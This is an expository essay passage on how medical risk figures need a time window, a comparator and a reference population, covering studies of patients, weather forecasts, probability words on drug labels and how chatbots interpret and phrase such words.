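Patients who saw the timeline rated their risk at 5.22 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.06 for those who saw the faces, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, which is close to a medium effect. The timeline was no worse than the faces on the trial's main outcome, how involved patients felt in the decision (83.6 against 81.9 out of 100). The two groups attached about the same importance to avoiding a heart attack or stroke. Schulberg and colleagues report that after three months, perceived risk had fallen in the timeline group but was still higher than in the faces group. The two groups remembered about the same number of the changes they had agreed with their GP.

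Besides changing the time window, the trial replaced faces with a timeline and a probability with an average time. "A heart attack or stroke in eight years on average" can sound like a prediction that the man will have one at 70. The display for treated men also gave the share of the group who would have one at all, 35.8%, but a patient could miss that. Some of the extra perceived risk may have come from this misunderstanding. The effect was strongest in patients under 46, who were only about an eighth of the sample, and the researchers didn't correct these secondary results for the number of tests.

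For *Absolute risk representation in cardiovascular disease prevention* (2010), Hill, Spink and colleagues asked 19 members of the public and 18 GPs in Australian focus groups whether they preferred a five-year or a ten-year risk. Most chose five years, and some said ten years was so remote that it gave people an excuse to put off changing their habits. Others thought a ten-year figure would be more dramatic or give them more time to plan. But all 16 formats the groups saw used five years, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced the answers.

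Australian guidelines class a 16% risk over five years as high. Most members of the public who were shown only that figure thought it was safe, because it was far below 75% or 80%. They knew the time window but not what counts as a high five-year risk. Naming the period is therefore necessary, but it may not stop readers from judging every percentage on the same scale.

The evidence on time frames is much weaker than the evidence on relative and absolute formats, which comes from dozens of studies reviewed by Cochrane and by Benda and colleagues. Schulberg and colleagues screened more than 16,000 records on cardiovascular risk and included 31 studies, but listed only two under time frames in their results. Bonner and colleagues also found little research comparing ways to show risk over time.

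Benda and colleagues' work is part of Making Numbers Meaningful, a project that reviews research on how people understand health numbers. Another paper from the project, *How Time-Trend Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format* (Sharma, Ancker and colleagues, 2025), covers how people read a probability that changes over time. That is a different task from noticing whether "7%" refers to five years or a lifetime. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) explains that the project puts the effects of varying the time period under a separate heading.

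The experiments above all stated a time period and tested which period worked better, whereas studies of relative risk left out the baseline and measured what people guessed. It is reasonable to expect readers to guess a missing time window too, but the time-period experiments don't show which one they would choose. Those experiments also all concern heart disease and stroke.

### Every window is a frame

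One objection to requiring a time window is that writers can choose one that pushes readers towards a conclusion. They can quote a 40-year-old's lifetime risk to alarm them, or their five-year risk to reassure them. One GP in the Australian groups favoured "whatever is the more impressive risk". Bonner and colleagues expect longer windows to make a risk look bigger because readers ignore the period, but note that a shorter window may feel more immediate. They warn that if a leaflet gives cancer risk over a lifetime and heart disease risk over ten years, cancer will look like the greater danger.

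The objection is correct, but leaving out the window doesn't avoid it. The number still depends on a period, and the reader can no longer see which one the writer picked.

A better reply gives the risk over two windows. Using Navar and colleagues' figures, a doctor could say: "Of 100 people like you, 15 will have a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years, and 50 will at some point in their lives." Together, the two figures show that 35 of those 50 people will have their first event more than ten years from now. In a pilot study of 40 people, *Identifying patient preferences for communicating risk estimates*, 53% preferred to see one disease over three periods and 43% preferred three diseases over one period. The difference and the sample are too small to show a general preference.

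With two windows, a statement about a drug would also need four risks instead of two, and it isn't clear that readers would understand the risks better than with one window. The patients in Navar and colleagues' study saw both periods, but as separate scenarios, so their answers don't show whether presenting the two together helps.

The decision often suggests a single window, such as the length of the mortgage for someone buying a house, or five years for someone starting a drug that their doctor will review in five years. Two windows are most useful when the harm may come long after the choice, as with smoking at 25. "Lifetime" is a poor default for a chatbot that doesn't know the user's age. As *Time matters* points out, a lifetime estimate that runs to age 90 covers 50 years for a 40-year-old but only ten for an 80-year-old.

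## The missing population

"You have a 10% chance of developing diabetes this year" contains a number and a time window, but it leaves open what the 10% is a share of. It could be 10% of all adults, of people the reader's age, or of people whose blood sugar is already high. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, compare "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" with "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". (People with prediabetes have blood sugar above normal but below the level at which doctors diagnose diabetes.)

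Trevena and colleagues warn that a reader of the shorter sentence might think the 10% covers a lifetime. If the yearly rate in their example stayed constant, about 65 of the 100 people would have diabetes within ten years. A reader without prediabetes could instead overestimate their risk by applying a high-risk group's figure to themselves. A chatbot that doesn't ask about blood sugar can't tell whether the reader has prediabetes.

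### Patients or occasions

Readers may not even take the percentage to be a share of people. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who told patients starting fluoxetine (Prozac) that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many became anxious. The psychiatrist later switched to saying that three to five of every ten patients have such a problem, which seemed to put people more at ease, and only then asked how patients had understood the original wording. Many had expected something to go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

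Suppose ten patients each have ten encounters. If four patients have trouble every time and six never do, 40 of the 100 encounters go wrong. The total is also 40 if all ten patients have trouble four times each. But a patient deciding whether to take the drug has a 40% chance of always having trouble if the 40% is a share of patients, and is certain to have trouble sometimes if it is a share of encounters.

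This is one doctor's anecdote, with no count of how many patients misunderstood. Gigerenzer and colleagues looked for the same confusion on a larger scale in how people interpret weather forecasts.

### A 30% chance of rain

In autumn 2002, researchers surveyed 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. Participants imagined a forecast of a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" and chose the best and worst of three interpretations: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. The researchers treated the third as correct, because meteorologists measure a forecast's accuracy by counting how many of the days with that forecast turn out wet.

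About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose "days", compared with a fifth to a third of people in the four European cities. The Europeans chose "time" most often, and most often picked "days" as the worst of the three. Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. One woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds were black.

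Familiarity with rain probabilities helped only a little. Dutch media had given them since 1975 and Greek media didn't give them at all, yet only New York's answers stood out. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives chose "days" slightly more often (a correlation of 0.2). Official explanations may have added to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website translated a chance of 30–70% as rain "in some places", which is the "region" interpretation.

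The exact shares depend on the options people saw. In a 1980 study by Murphy and colleagues, 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, chose between longer descriptions. Only 3% picked "time" and 3% picked "area". Most of the others chose either the correct answer, rain at any one point in the area, or a more popular wrong answer, rain somewhere in the area.

The misreading also didn't change behaviour much. People who chose "days" said they would take an umbrella once the chance of rain reached 56% on average, compared with 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". But the fluoxetine patients had more to lose from misunderstanding than someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

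Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest explaining a 30 percent chance of rain by adding that it rains on 3 of every 10 occasions when meteorologists make this forecast. This is clear, but it refers to days with the same forecast instead of days with similar weather, and the two proportions agree only if the forecasters are well calibrated. In GBH's *Pop quiz 20 percent chance of rain do you need an umbrella* (2014), the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg imagines finding 1,000 days with similar weather, 200 of them followed by rain. "Similar" also needs defining, because days can be similar in pressure, temperature or season, and each choice could select a different 1,000 days with a different share of rain.

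### One person, many groups

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem, which the English logician John Venn described in the nineteenth century. Every person has countless properties and so belongs to countless groups, and logic alone doesn't determine which group is the right source for that person's probability.

Venn considered the problem mild when one group lies inside another, such as people with a dangerous job within the whole population. The figure for the smaller group then usually fits better. The problem is worse when groups only partly overlap. In Venn's invented example, living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether an English person with tuberculosis should live there. Venn thought most people would follow the tuberculosis figure.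 Choosing it relies on medical knowledge that neither statistic contains, namely that the state of someone's lungs probably matters more than their birthplace.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued in *Probability and Induction*, a chapter published in 1938, that one event can't show that a probability was right. Someone who gives a die a 5/6 chance of landing above one learns almost nothing from a single throw, because a higher number would fit 3/4 just as well and a one wouldn't refute either. A long series of throws can distinguish the two probabilities. Reichenbach concluded that a probability always refers to a class of events, even when everyday language hides this. A doctor who calls a patient's death from tuberculosis highly probable is referring to how often people die in similar cases.

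Reichenbach anticipated the objection that a patient's friend wants to know "his personal chance", not statistics about strangers. He admitted that this sounds convincing but rejected it. His practical rule was to use the narrowest group with reliable statistics. The rule permits no conclusion when a patient belongs to two overlapping groups and nobody has data on the overlap. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that this is too strict and that a reasonable estimate is often possible.

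Defining probability as a degree of belief doesn't seem to avoid the problem. Jonathan Fuller has defended this definition for medicine, where "10%" would express how strongly a doctor expects the outcome in one patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the doctor still has to decide which facts should determine that belief. Alan Hájek has argued more generally that other theories of probability have their own versions of the problem, unless they are too empty to guide decisions. Devanesan's reply seems right for a chatbot too, because calling its figure a belief doesn't settle whether the belief should rest on the user's age, their smoking or both.

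### Three groups, three rates

Suppose that researchers follow 10,000 people aged 55 to 64 for ten years and count how many have a heart attack (all the figures in this example are invented). Maria is 60, smokes and runs regularly, so she belongs to all three of these groups:

| Group, all aged 55 to 64 | People | Had a heart attack within ten years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the study | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |
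| Smokers | 1,500 | 180 | 12% |
| Regular runners | 400 | 12 | 3% |

A chatbot could tell Maria that her risk is 6%, 12% or 3%, and each figure would come from a correct statistic. The figure she gets may depend on which facts she happens to mention.

The table doesn't contain enough information to calculate the heart attack rate among people who both smoke and run. Suppose there are 40 of them. Anywhere from none to all of the 12 runners who had heart attacks could be smokers, so the rate among smoking runners could be anything from 0% to 30%.

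Suppose the researchers find three heart attacks among the 40, a rate of 7.5%. This group resembles Maria most closely, but a single extra case would have raised the rate to 10%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 20%, which includes all three rates in the table. For the full 10,000 people, the interval is only 5.5% to 6.5%.

A narrower group resembles the person more closely but provides less data. Each extra characteristic that researchers match makes the group smaller, and halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many people. Venn advised narrowing the group until the loss in numbers outweighs the gain in resemblance. Researchers can use statistical criteria to make that trade-off consistently, but only among characteristics that someone has recorded.

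Researchers can also use a model to estimate Maria's risk. Smokers in the table have twice the average risk and runners have half, so a simple model that multiplies these effects gives Maria a risk of 6% × 2 × 0.5 = 6%. The model uses data from all 10,000 people, but it assumes that smoking raises runners' risk in the same proportion as everyone else's, and 40 people are far too few to test that.

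### What naming the group achieves

Anyone with the records can check the claim that about 12 of 100 smokers aged 55 to 64 have a heart attack within ten years, but they can't check the claim that "Maria's risk is 12%", because it is compatible with her having a heart attack and with her not having one.

Risk figures can be perfectly calibrated across a group without giving each person's own probability. Suppose one chatbot tells all 10,000 people in the study that their risk is 6%. Since 600 of them have heart attacks, it is perfectly calibrated. A second chatbot tells the smokers 12% and the other 8,500 people 4.9%. It is also calibrated, to within rounding, but its figure differs from the first chatbot's for every person. The second chatbot is more useful because it identifies people at higher risk. But someone could split its groups again, by blood pressure for instance, and get different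 figures that were just as well calibrated.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the reference class problem is easier when a statistical system makes predictions about many people at once. One reason is that if two systems disagree about thousands of people, researchers can count those people's outcomes, which can show that at least one system is wrong. The paper accepts that purely statistical tools can't solve the problem for one individual.

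A writer can still be clear about where a figure comes from and what it leaves out. A chatbot could tell Maria: "Among smokers your age, about 12 in 100 have a heart attack within ten years. That doesn't take your running into account, and runners tend to have a lower risk." This lets her see whether she belongs to the group and which way the figure may be off. (For some people, no group with usable data comes close.)

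### Sentences that name no quantity

"Statins reduce heart attacks" is a generic, a sentence that generalises about a category without a percentage or a word such as "all", "most" or "some". Cohen (2022), in *Genericity*, notes that every known human language has generics, but that their meaning is far from clear. For example, "Birds fly" sounds true even though penguins don't fly.

A generic can apply to almost any share of the group it describes. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the examples "Squares have four sides", which has no exceptions, "Ducks lay eggs", which applies only to some ducks, and "Pit bulls attack children", which is true of very few pit bulls. Cilleruelo, Allaway and colleagues (2025) found in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* that about 20% of the generics they analysed expressed weak generalisations.

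People don't judge generics by frequency alone. As Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, point out, people accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. They reanalysed ratings from a 2022 study by Ryu and colleagues, which fitted a formula to 64 sentences that attribute a property to a category:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

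A is how acceptable people find the sentence, from −3 to +3. P is how likely they think a member of the category is to have the property, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the property points to that category instead of similar ones, from −3 to +3. For a distinctive property with P = 10 and C = 2, A is 0.71, so people tend to accept the sentence. For a common but undistinctive property with P = 50 and C = −1, A is −0.47, so they tend to reject it.

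These studies didn't test drug warnings, but if warnings work the same way, readers could accept "This drug causes liver failure" even when very few users are affected, as long as liver failure is unusual with similar drugs. Statements about benefits can also leave out how many people are affected. "The drug prevents hip fractures" is true of the osteoporosis drug with a number needed to treat of 20, although about 19 of every 20 people who take it for three years would have had the same outcome without it.

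Abassy and colleagues had twelve language models rate the same kinds of sentence. The models' ratings reflected a trade-off between frequency and distinctiveness much as people's do, though less clearly, and depended most on whether the statement was factually true. Factual truth is a poor safeguard for risk statements, since a generic can be true whether it applies to nearly everyone or to hardly anyone.

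### How broadly readers take a generic

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how people and chatbots interpret scientific generics. They recruited 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, and collected 50 sets of responses each from two 2025 models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The study used 18 research conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each appeared as a generic, in the past tense ("reduced") or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests".

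Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. Across all groups, the past tense lowered the rating for how widely a conclusion applied by 0.36 points compared with the generic, and hedging lowered it by 0.30. These are the ratings of generics, as differences from laypeople's:

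| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Likelihood of using or sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Both chatbots rated generics higher than laypeople did on every measure, although Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. The relevant experts mostly gave lower ratings than laypeople. So when a scientist writes "statins reduce heart attacks" with certain patients in mind, readers may apply the claim to more people, and a chatbot that relays it to them may apply it to more people still.

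When asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 26 of 50 responses, compared with 2 of 50 for DeepSeek and 19 of 432 people. ChatGPT-5's preference fits the finding in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) that models overgeneralise when they summarise studies, but the two chatbots differ too much for this preference to be a trait of language models in general.

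The higher ratings aren't necessarily mistakes. DeepSeek often cited related research to justify its answers, and someone who knows the other trials has more reason to believe a claim about statins. The scale also didn't separate how broad a claim sounds from how broadly the participant believes it holds. Fifty runs of one chatbot show how consistently it answers and aren't equivalent to a sample of 50 readers.

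Writers often change "reduce" to "reduced" in a generic claim to signal that the finding concerns only the people in a study. Laypeople still rated past-tense conclusions as applying widely, and their ratings were well above the experts'. Some of the conclusions named a group, as in "Patients with endometriosis are at greater risk of infertility", but a patient who reads that still can't tell whether infertility affects 2 in 100 women like her or 50 in 100.

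## Risk words and ratings in place of numbers

"Liver damage is rare with this medicine" gives no figure for the risk and leaves out all three anchors. The reader can't tell whether "rare" covers a week of treatment or ten years, whether it applies to people who already have liver disease, or whether it includes cases that would have happened without the medicine. "You are at high risk" and "Risk: 4 out of 5" have the same gaps. Because "rare" sounds complete, readers may not think to ask "over how long?", as they might with a bare "7%".

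The same word can also refer to different populations and time periods. Vanderbilt Health notes that the US National Institutes of Health calls a disease rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans at any one time, or under 1 in 1,650. A rare side effect on a European medicine label affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of the people who take the medicine. The fractions are similar, but the first is a share of everyone in the country on a given day, and the second is a share of patients over a course of treatment.

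### "Rare" on a European medicine label

The European Commission's 2009 guideline on the product summaries that doctors use defines five words for the frequency of side effects:

| Word | Share of patients | Patients per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 1,000 or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | 100 to 999 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | 10 to 99 |
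| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to under 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 9 |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 |

These bands have no fixed time window. Under the guideline, companies should normally use the "most representative exposure period" for their product, such as one week, three months or one year. The choice of period can change which word applies. If 0.3% of users get a rash each month (an invented figure), about 0.9% get one within three months, which is "uncommon", and about 3.5% within a year, which is "common".

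The bands don't include a comparator either. The frequency counts everyone who had the reaction while taking the drug, without subtracting the rate among people on a placebo. If 9% of patients on a drug and 8% on a placebo have headaches, headache is a "common" side effect, although the drug accounts for only about one case per 100 patients. Companies may add the placebo rate when a common or serious reaction also occurs without the drug, but they don't have to. They list a reaction only if the drug could plausibly have caused it, so a reader might reasonably assume that the drug caused every case in the count.

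The population is defined more clearly. Companies should use data from patients who took the recommended dose for the recommended time, and they can describe the risks for children or people with kidney disease separately if those risks differ.

A drug's label can call a reaction "rare" when nobody in the trials had it. Suppose a reaction is first reported after a drug goes on sale, and none of the 3,600 people in its trials had it. If each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. The company therefore takes 3 ÷ 3,600, or 1 in 1,200, as the highest plausible risk and labels the reaction "rare", although the true risk could be 1 in 100,000.

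The European Medicines Agency's label template lists each word beside its range of fractions, again without a time period or a comparator. US patients often don't get even the fractions. *PlainPairs* (2026) found a percentage in only 3.3% of the Medication Guides written for patients, compared with 91.5% of the side-effect sections written for prescribers.

### What patients take the words to mean

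Few patients seem to use the official definitions. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 120 people taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put its probability at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who read the numerical equivalent. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. In a survey of 1,003 English adults, 81.2% thought a "common" mild side effect affects more than 1 in 10 people, which the official definition rules out.

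An experiment by Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, tested whether a number corrects the word. The participants were 141 Dutch people who had had cancer. They imagined that they had advanced colon cancer and were considering chemotherapy, and then read about four side effects, such as fatigue and nerve damage. Half saw only "common" or "very common", and half also saw "10 out of 100" or "40 out of 100". For two of the four side effects, the sentence named a group that matched the participant, such as men aged 65 to 69 with advanced colon cancer. Participants then estimated their own chance of having each side effect:

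| Side effect described as | Matching group named? | Average estimate, word alone | Average estimate, word and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (10 out of 100) | No | 64.8% | 34.3% |
| Common (10 out of 100) | Yes | 70.1% | 32.9% |
| Very common (40 out of 100) | No | 71.0% | 53.5% |
| Very common (40 out of 100) | Yes | 78.9% | 54.0% |

The number roughly halved the estimates for "common", but they were still more than three times too high. Some of that excess may not be a mistake. The question was about the participant's own chance, and about three-quarters of participants had already experienced fatigue, so they may have had reasons to expect it again. (By the European limits, 10 out of 100 is also just high enough to count as "very common".)

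The word may also explain some of the remaining excess, but this experiment can't separate its effect from the number's because nobody saw the number without the word. In another trial that Yang and colleagues describe, 339 people read about the side effects of paclitaxel, a cancer drug. Adding a word to a numerical range raised their estimates for every side effect, and four of the increases were statistically significant.

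Naming the group raised patients' estimates by five to eight points when there was no number, moving them further from the true figure, but made no significant difference when there was one. Vromans and colleagues suggest that patients took the tailored labels too personally. So adding an anchor to a risk word, such as the population in "common in men like you", doesn't necessarily help.

### What chatbots take them to mean

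Patients can ask a chatbot what their doctor or leaflet meant by "rare". Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, simulated such questions in March 2025 with ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They sent each model 800 prompts, which covered ten words and varied how serious the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious.

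In the first experiment, the researchers asked the questions as an ordinary patient might and counted how often the reply contained no numerical interpretation. In the second, they instructed the models to give a single probability. The last column below shows results from that experiment for calm questions about mild conditions.

| Model | Gave no number, all prompts | Serious conditions | Anxious wording | "Common" means, on average |
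|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% | 65.5% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% | 16.5% |

Anxious wording from patients multiplied the odds of a reply without a number by 4.63, and a serious condition multiplied them by 3.25. If a model otherwise omitted the number half the time, those ratios would raise the share to about 82% and 76%, respectively. Replies to anxious patients were also 69% longer.

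Leaving out the number isn't always a fault. A doctor who says "rare" may not be using the European definition, in which case the word has no single correct numerical equivalent. But a chatbot could still give the European range and add that the doctor may have meant something else. A patient's anxiety is a poor reason to withhold the number, because it doesn't change how many people have the side effect.

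When the models did give numbers, their answers for several words were far from the European bands:

| Word | Laypeople's average | European band | Average of the four models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.0% | 0.01–0.1% | 4.2% | 1.6%, 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 17.6% | 0.1–1% | 11.8% | 9.5%, 15.0% |
| Unlikely | 17.7% | None | 19.2% | 18.0%, 20.5% |
| Possible | 43.3% | None | 30.0% | 13.8%, 55.5% |
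| Common | 58.7% | 1–10% | 36.2% | 16.5%, 65.5% |
| Very common | 60.1% | 10% or more | 64.8% | 41.8%, 80.0% |
| Probable | 69.9% | None | 69.5% | 63.0%, 75.0% |
| Likely | 71.9% | None | 69.1% | 66.8%, 74.2% |
| Usual | 75.4% | None | 42.0% | 15.1%, 52.5% |
| Very likely | 84.3% | None | 82.2% | 77.0%, 90.0% |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models follow laypeople more closely than official guidance and may therefore amplify patients' misunderstandings. The results for "rare" fit this conclusion, since the models' average is less than half the laypeople's figure but 42 times the top of the European band. The results for "common" fit it less well. All four models exceeded the European limit of 10%, but Claude's 16.5% is much closer to that limit than to the laypeople's 58.7%.

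Claude also gave almost the same percentage for three words with very different meanings, putting "uncommon" at 15.0%, "usual" at 15.1% and "common" at 16.5%. Anxious wording or a serious condition significantly changed the percentage for 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word.

The study asked models to interpret a word someone else had used. It didn't measure which words models choose when they describe a risk themselves. A model that takes "common" to mean 36% might still call a 5% risk "common", for instance because it is repeating a leaflet's wording.

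### Newer models, in both directions

Two studies from 2026 tested later models. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a whole number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but their numbers tended to be higher. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, whereas the models' add up to about 96. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at 37. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but didn't bring them closer to people's.

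The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5. For four small models, the average difference was 26 to 28 points, which is worse than the 25-point average error from answering 50 every time.

Petridis and colleagues warn that a reader who sees "side effects are unlikely" may infer a lower risk than the model's own estimate. This is plausible for models whose words and numbers agree in both directions. But Jackson and colleagues found that laypeople attached higher numbers to "rare" and "uncommon" than the models did, so no single correction would work for every risk word.

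Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested the choice of words directly by having models choose among seven phrases. Each prompt contained 100 simulated probabilities clustered around a value between 5% and 95%. The calibration score rewarded stronger phrases for higher probabilities. To penalize a narrow vocabulary, the researchers multiplied the score by log k ÷ log 7, where k is the number of phrases the model used. A model that used only four phrases, always in the right order, would score 0.71.

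GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and always chose the same phrase when a prompt was repeated. Qwen3-32B scored 0.78, Qwen3-4B 0.70 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.57, while five other small models scored between 0.18 and 0.51. A high score shows only that the phrases are in order, so the researchers also compared the choices with published numerical ranges for each phrase. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41. Giving the models the central value didn't improve their choices, so they seem to have difficulty choosing the words rather than summarising the data.

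These results suggest that the larger 2026 models use probability words much more coherently than small ones, at least for moderate and high probabilities. Many medical risks are much lower. Three of the five European bands lie entirely below 1%, a range that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues didn't test and that Petridis and colleagues' whole-number scale can represent only as 0. An average error of 4.5 points hardly matters near 50%, but an error of that size could turn a risk of 1 in 1,000 into almost 5 in 100.

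Some of these words can also express confidence in a claim instead of the frequency of an event. "It's possible that this drug causes liver damage" might mean that the evidence is weak, or that the damage is well established but affects few users. A reader who doesn't know which meaning applies can't estimate the risk from the word. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied words of confidence in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and other models, and found that "possible" often went with much less uncertainty in the models than in people.

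### Four out of five

A rating is no more exact than a word unless each point on the scale is defined. "Risk: 4 out of 5" could describe a likely small loss or an unlikely catastrophe, because the rating can combine probability and severity in any proportion.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether such ratings stay the same when the same odds are worded differently. They wrote 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes, such as whether to put $8,000 of savings into a friend's startup. One version gave a 60% chance of a positive outcome, and another gave a 40% chance that the outcome would not be positive. Seven models then gave a recommendation and a risk level from 1 to 5, with no explanation of what each level meant.

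The version about failure raised the risk level by 0.285 points on average, the same as if about 28 in every 100 ratings had gone up by one level. The increase ranged from 0.07 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.20 and GPT-5 at 0.28. It was largest, at 0.54, when the chance of success was 20%. Three people also read a sample of 140 pairs of answers without knowing which version had produced them, and they rated the answers to the failure version as presenting more risk (3.51 against 3.24).

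The recommendation changed in 32% of cases, usually to or from "uncertain". It switched between "yes" and "no" in fewer than 1% of cases. Random variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, the recommendation changed about 7% of the time when the same version was repeated, compared with 34% when the version was switched.

The missing half of the information seems to matter, because the remedy that worked best was to supply it. When the prompt stated both the 60% and the 40%, the average shift in the risk level fell from 0.36 points to about zero. Instructing the models to work out the other probability themselves reduced it only to 0.15. The two versions are arguably not fully equivalent, though, since a person who mentions only the chance of failure may be hinting at a worry.

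A stable rating can still be uninformative. One of the health scenarios gives a 60% chance that a treatment will lead to a positive outcome, but omits the time frame and the share of patients who would improve without treatment. A model could rate this treatment 3 every time, even though the scenario leaves open whether it helps 2 or 50 of every 100 patients.

Developers could define the levels, for example by making 4 mean "a 10–30% chance of losing money within five years". The rating would then work like a European frequency band with a time window added.

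### What a number repairs

Stating a risk as a number makes disagreements about its size visible. If a chatbot uses "rare" to mean 4% and a pharmacist uses it to mean 1 in 1,000, they will appear to agree when both call a side effect "rare". If the chatbot instead writes "about 4% of people get this side effect", the pharmacist can see the mistake and correct it.

When the data support only a rough estimate, a writer can give a range, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100". If no estimate is possible, the European labels use "not known", which is more informative than "rare" because it doesn't imply that the risk is small.

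But "4%" still needs a time window, a comparator and a population. Even the most detailed sentences that Vromans and colleagues used gave only a number and the patient's sex, age group and disease, with no period or comparator. Someone reading about fatigue couldn't tell whether it lasted for days or years, or how many patients like them would be exhausted without chemotherapy. A complete version would be: "Of 100 men your age with advanced colon cancer, about 40 have severe fatigue in the six months after starting chemotherapy, compared with about 25 of 100 who don't have chemotherapy" (the 25 and the six-month period are invented).

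## How often models leave the anchors out

No published study seems to have counted how often a language model's risk statements include a comparator, a time window and a population. Several related studies measure whether answers contain numbers, how well answers meet a guideline, or whether a summary goes beyond the research it summarises. Most found large gaps, but nearly all concern health, and many tested models that newer ones have since replaced.

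### What a decision aid should contain

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, booklet or website that helps someone choose between medical options. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) describe what a good one contains. Berghold, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension*, used a 44-item checklist based on these standards. Several of its items concern probabilities. According to the five that bear most closely on the anchors, a decision aid should:

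- give the probabilities of the outcomes of each option
- name the group of patients (the reference class) that the probabilities apply to
- give the event rates, meaning how often each outcome happens
- use the same time period for every option, when feasible
- use the same denominator for every option, when feasible, so "5 in 1,000" and "4 in 1,000" instead of "1 in 200" and "1 in 250".

Another item is the natural course of the condition if the patient does nothing, which is often the comparator. Together the items cover all three anchors, so they are a reasonable standard for judging a chatbot's answer about a medical decision.

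But a tool can count as a decision aid without meeting any of these items. To qualify, it only has to meet six other criteria, such as describing the benefits and harms of each option, and it can do that without stating how likely each benefit or harm is.

There is good evidence for including numbers. Trevena and colleagues cite 16 trials of decision aids in which people who received numerical estimates were 1.7 times as likely to understand the risks accurately as people who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1).

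Germany has a similar standard for health information in general. In 2017 a group of health scientists, information providers and patient representatives published the *Guideline Evidence-based Health Information*, which makes 21 recommendations on matters such as how to present frequencies and when to use graphics. Researchers check texts against it with a checklist called MAPPinfo (Mapping Health Information Quality). Lühnen, Berger-Höger and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a training program to support the application of the Guideline*, describe its 21 to 23 items, which fall into four categories:

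| Category | Examples of items |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Target group, aim of the text |
| Transparency | Authors, funding, conflicts of interest, date, sources |
| Content | Options, how common the condition is, benefits, harms, uncertainty |
| Presentation | How the text presents the numbers, neutral language, balanced framing |

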